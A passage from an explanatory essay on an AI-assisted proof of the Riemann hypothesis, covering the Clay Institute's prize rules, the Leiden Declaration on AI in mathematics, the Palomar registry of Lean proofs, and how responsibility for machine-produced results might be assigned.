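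The outside checks covered the theorem but not Anthropic's account of how Claude helped to prove it. Without access to the model and its records, outsiders can't tell how many attempts failed, what the work cost, or how much Alpöge guided it. These gaps don't affect whether the hypothesis is true, but an investor who treats the proof as evidence of what Claude can do is relying on Anthropic and its employee.

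### The Clay Institute's rules

The Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, has offered $1 million for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis since 2000. Its certificate is much harder to get than the one from the Lean and Mathlib communities. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), which dates from September 2018, sets these conditions:

- A refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute must publish the solution. It needs a named editorial board and a process that ensures experts in the field verify papers.
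- At least two years must pass after publication.
- The solution must win general acceptance among mathematicians worldwide. The institute can judge this from articles, conferences and awards.
- If the institute then thinks the solution deserves detailed study, a committee of at least three people, including two experts on the problem, examines it and reports back.

The institute makes every final decision itself. It owes nobody an explanation and normally keeps its deliberations secret for 50 years. This protects it from pressure, but leaves an author whose solution is rejected with no explanation to challenge. Such secrecy would be unacceptable in a drug regulator, but it is easier to defend here because the institute is giving away its own money and nobody else has to accept its verdict.

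By early December no journal had published a full, human-readable account of Alpöge's proof, so the two-year wait had not begun. If a journal took as long to publish one as the *Annals of Mathematics* took with Thomas Hales's proof, it would appear in 2033, and the institute could not award the prize before 2035. The institute can relax its conditions for the journal if experts advise that a published solution is probably correct, and it can also rewrite the rules.

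Martin Bridson, the institute's president, said that its rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era", International Business Times Australia reports. The rules do not require the winner to have found the proof without a machine, or even to understand it. But they provide for prizes to a person, to several solvers, or to "their heirs", wording that is not well suited to an AI system.

Bridson told BBC News that discussions were continuing and the institute had not reached a decision, according to Geekweek's *Wielkie odkrycie matematyczne z udziałem AI. Kto zgarnie milion dolarów?*. There was no later report of a decision. UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize* adds that the institute will consider an award once formal verification is complete. Outsiders had already done a check in Lean, so "formal verification" may refer to the institute's own procedure.

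The two-year wait seems excessive if its only purpose is to catch mistakes, because software can now do that faster. It also gives mathematicians time to find out how much the proof relies on earlier work, which the institute considers when it decides who deserves the prize. The wait may also help people understand the argument, although the rules don't require anyone to understand it.

### The Leiden Declaration

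Mathematicians had tried to set standards for AI-assisted results before the Riemann proof appeared. Jarod Alper, Michael Barany and 14 colleagues published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) on 2 June, after a conference in Leiden the previous September. The International Mathematical Union, which represents mathematicians' organisations around the world, endorsed it the same day.

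The declaration calls for people to remain responsible for mathematics. If mathematicians use AI in published research, it says, responsibility for correctness should rest "exclusively with the human authors", who should also check that they have credited earlier work. Papers should include a section disclosing the tools and computing resources used. Results should still go through peer review, which a press release or blog post can't replace. The declaration also calls for public laboratories that study automated mathematics and are financially independent of industry.

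They were particularly worried about companies that publicise results "on market timelines" before other mathematicians can evaluate them. Alpöge's announcement partly fits that description, since he released the proof without peer review in the week of the share sale. But he disclosed Claude's role and published everything others needed to check the theorem, which is more than many researchers do in conventional papers.

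Weinreich, who wants mathematicians to reject AI altogether, complains that the declaration is optional and too open to interpretation by its signatories. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, released four months after the declaration with no human authors, support his first complaint, since the mathematical union had no power to stop the company. Weinreich also points out that people who produce proofs for companies have little reason to wait for slow journals, because they can get credit from their colleagues by publishing the work themselves.

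Requiring peer review could also mean relying on a weaker check. No group of referees can read 17 million lines, and a journal would learn less from their attempt than Sutherland did from running several checkers. Referees would be more useful examining the formal statement, the references and any written explanation.

Exclusive human responsibility may also let AI companies off too lightly. If a company advertises its system as a reliable mathematician and a student publishes a false proof the system wrote, the student should answer for publishing it, but the company should also answer for its advertisement.

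### A registry of formal proofs

A public record of who checked what makes some of these standards easier to apply. In August 2026 the mathematician Kim Morrison launched Palomar, a registry of mathematics that people have verified in Lean. *Palomar*, a post on What's new, describes the registry as a way to help readers who aren't experts in Lean.

Reservoir's *PalomarTemplate* shows how a submission works. One short file contains the formal statement, so people can read it without opening the proof. A second file connects that statement to the full proof, and a comparison tool tests whether the two match. Another file describes the result in ordinary language. It also records the authors, how much they used automation, and who has reviewed the work, including the match between the formal statement and the description.

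Such a record would make a mismatch like the one in OpenAI's Calderón results easier to notice, because a reader would only have to compare a short statement with its description. But the person who submits a proof also fills in the record, so an entry about faithfulness is worth little unless it names a reviewer who understands the subject and had no part in the proof. Such a registry also can't show whether a theorem is important, or whether its authors took the idea from someone else.

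### Answering for work nobody can follow

The Leiden Declaration would make Alpöge responsible even for the parts of the argument he only relayed from Claude. It may seem unfair to hold people responsible for something they can't follow. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they take the blame for an automated system as the front of a car absorbs a crash. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver, who had not been watching the road, later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber.

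It is sometimes fair to hold people responsible for work they haven't followed in detail. Since 2002, US law has required the chief executive and the finance chief of every listed company to certify its financial reports personally. Neither could examine every payment. They certify that, as far as they know, the reports are not misleading, and that they have set up controls to catch mistakes and tested whether those controls work. They risk prison for knowingly certifying a false report, but not for every error an accountant makes.

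A scientist could take responsibility for an AI result on similar terms. She would answer for choosing suitable checks, reporting them honestly, and correcting the record if someone found a mistake. This is fair only if she has enough time and can refuse to sign without losing her job. Suppose a company asks her to approve 200 AI-written papers a month, of which 2% are wrong, and she has time to examine ten. She will probably miss nearly all of the roughly four wrong papers each month, and the manager who set that pace is more to blame for this than she is.

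The number theorist can meet these terms. She could tell the government office that she has read the formal statement and it covers the cipher, that three checkers written by different programmers accepted the proof, and that neither she nor anyone she knows has followed the argument. She can defend each of those claims. The mistake is hers if the statement does not cover the cipher, but she has done her job even if all three checkers share a flaw that nobody had suspected. The office should already have decided what it would do if the theorem turned out to be false.
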